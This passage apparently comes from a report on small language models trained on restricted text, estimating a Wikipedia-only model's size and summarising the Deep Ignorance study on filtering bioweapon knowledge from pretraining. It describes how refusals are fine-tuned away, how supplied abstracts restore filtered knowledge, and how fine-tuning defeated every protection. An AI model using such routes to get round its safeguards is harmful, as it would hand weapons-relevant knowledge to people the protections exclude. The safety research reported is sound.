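A rough calculation shows how large a Wikipedia-only model could be. The copy of English Wikipedia that Lewis and colleagues used in 2020 filled 21 million passages of 100 words, or 2.1 billion words. The encyclopedia has grown since then, so let us allow 5 billion. English text averages about 1.33 tokens per word. Drinkall and colleagues and Kocur both use a rule of thumb, the Chinchilla ratio, of about 20 training tokens for each weight:

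$$\frac{5\text{ billion words}\times 1.33\text{ tokens per word}}{20\text{ tokens per weight}}\approx 330\text{ million weights}$$

The 2.1 billion words of the older copy would give 140 million weights. The table compares the larger estimate with the models in this section. The comparison is approximate because token counts depend on the tokenizer, and for Lüshi-1840 each Chinese character is a token.

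| Model | Tokens of text | Weights | Tokens of text per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiMaGPT | 2.5 billion | 117 million | 21 |
| Wikipedia alone, by the rule | 6.7 billion | 330 million | 20 |
| Largest Polish model | 6.7 billion | 349 million | 19 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 1.24 billion | 983 million | 1.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 54 billion | 7.24 billion | 7.5 |
| Talkie-1930 | 260 billion | 13 billion | 20 |

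By this estimate, a Wikipedia-only model would be about one-twentieth the size of TypewriterLM, which retains little information and scores barely above chance on harder science questions. The largest Polish model is a better guide to what to expect. It writes grammatical Polish and can keep a scene going for a while, but it can put events in the wrong order, as in one story where a servant enters the room before knocking.

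The rule gives the best model size for a given amount of computation, and builders can exceed that size by training on the text more than once. TypewriterLM has 7.5 tokens of text per weight, but with repeats it was trained on about 19. Repeated text helps less than new text, though. In Kocur's experiment, a second pass improved the models' predictions about half as much as moving to the next larger model. The largest model also had the widest gap between how well it predicted text it was trained on and text it wasn't, a sign that it was starting to memorise. Lüshi-1840 was trained on its corpus 4.8 times. If a Wikipedia-only model did the same, and every pass counted as new text, the rule would allow 1.6 billion weights, less than a quarter of TypewriterLM's.

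Wikipedia has no scanning errors and has more facts per page than scanned books. If we apply the 30% and 70% from Levine and colleagues directly to the amount of text, 6.7 billion clean tokens would be equivalent to between 10 and 22 billion scanned ones. Even this generous estimate is far below TypewriterLM's 54 billion.

A builder could also get more training text by rewriting each article many times, as Lin and colleagues did for WikiExpert. But the rewriting requires a capable language model trained on much more than Wikipedia, and that model's knowledge could leak into the rewritten articles, just as Claude's could leak into Talkie. Even WikiExpert, which started from a general model, missed most of the hard factual questions in its test.

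The finished model would also need conversational training, which encyclopedia articles don't provide. It would still need an index to cite its sources, and small models are bad at reading the passages a search returns.

### Leaving one subject out

A builder can also train a model on almost everything and leave out one subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to release models whose weights anyone could download, without supplying knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. Training a finished model to refuse questions about such weapons offers little protection, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away.

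The researchers filtered the training text in two steps. They first searched each document for terms from a list linked to the subject. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. The researchers then used a small classifier to select which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the total.

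The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test for this subject, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

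The knowledge missing from the filtered models was also hard to restore. The researchers trained these models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted relearning it better than those with earlier kinds of protection, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the protections the researchers had added to an unfiltered model after training.

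However, the filtered models could use the missing knowledge when a document supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but easy with it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Similarly, Talkie was trained on text that predates digital computers, but it could sometimes write a correct one-line Python program after seeing a few examples of Python code in the prompt.

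So filtering does not limit what a model can say once it has a search tool, and retrieved documents can also weaken refusals. The researchers therefore added a second protection, circuit breaking, which trains the model to scramble its internal processing of a subject. Models with both protections resisted answering even when given the abstract. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the subject and also supplied the abstract, every combination of protections failed.

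The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive knowledge out of the model and putting it in a database that only trusted users can query. The company could then grant or withdraw access without retraining the model.

Filtering may work less well on skills than on facts. If a company removed all material about cyberattacks from a model's training text, it would still have to keep material about how software works to avoid ruining the model's ability to program. Breaking into software depends heavily on that same knowledge, so a capable model might work out much of what was removed. It might also read the missing material in a prompt.
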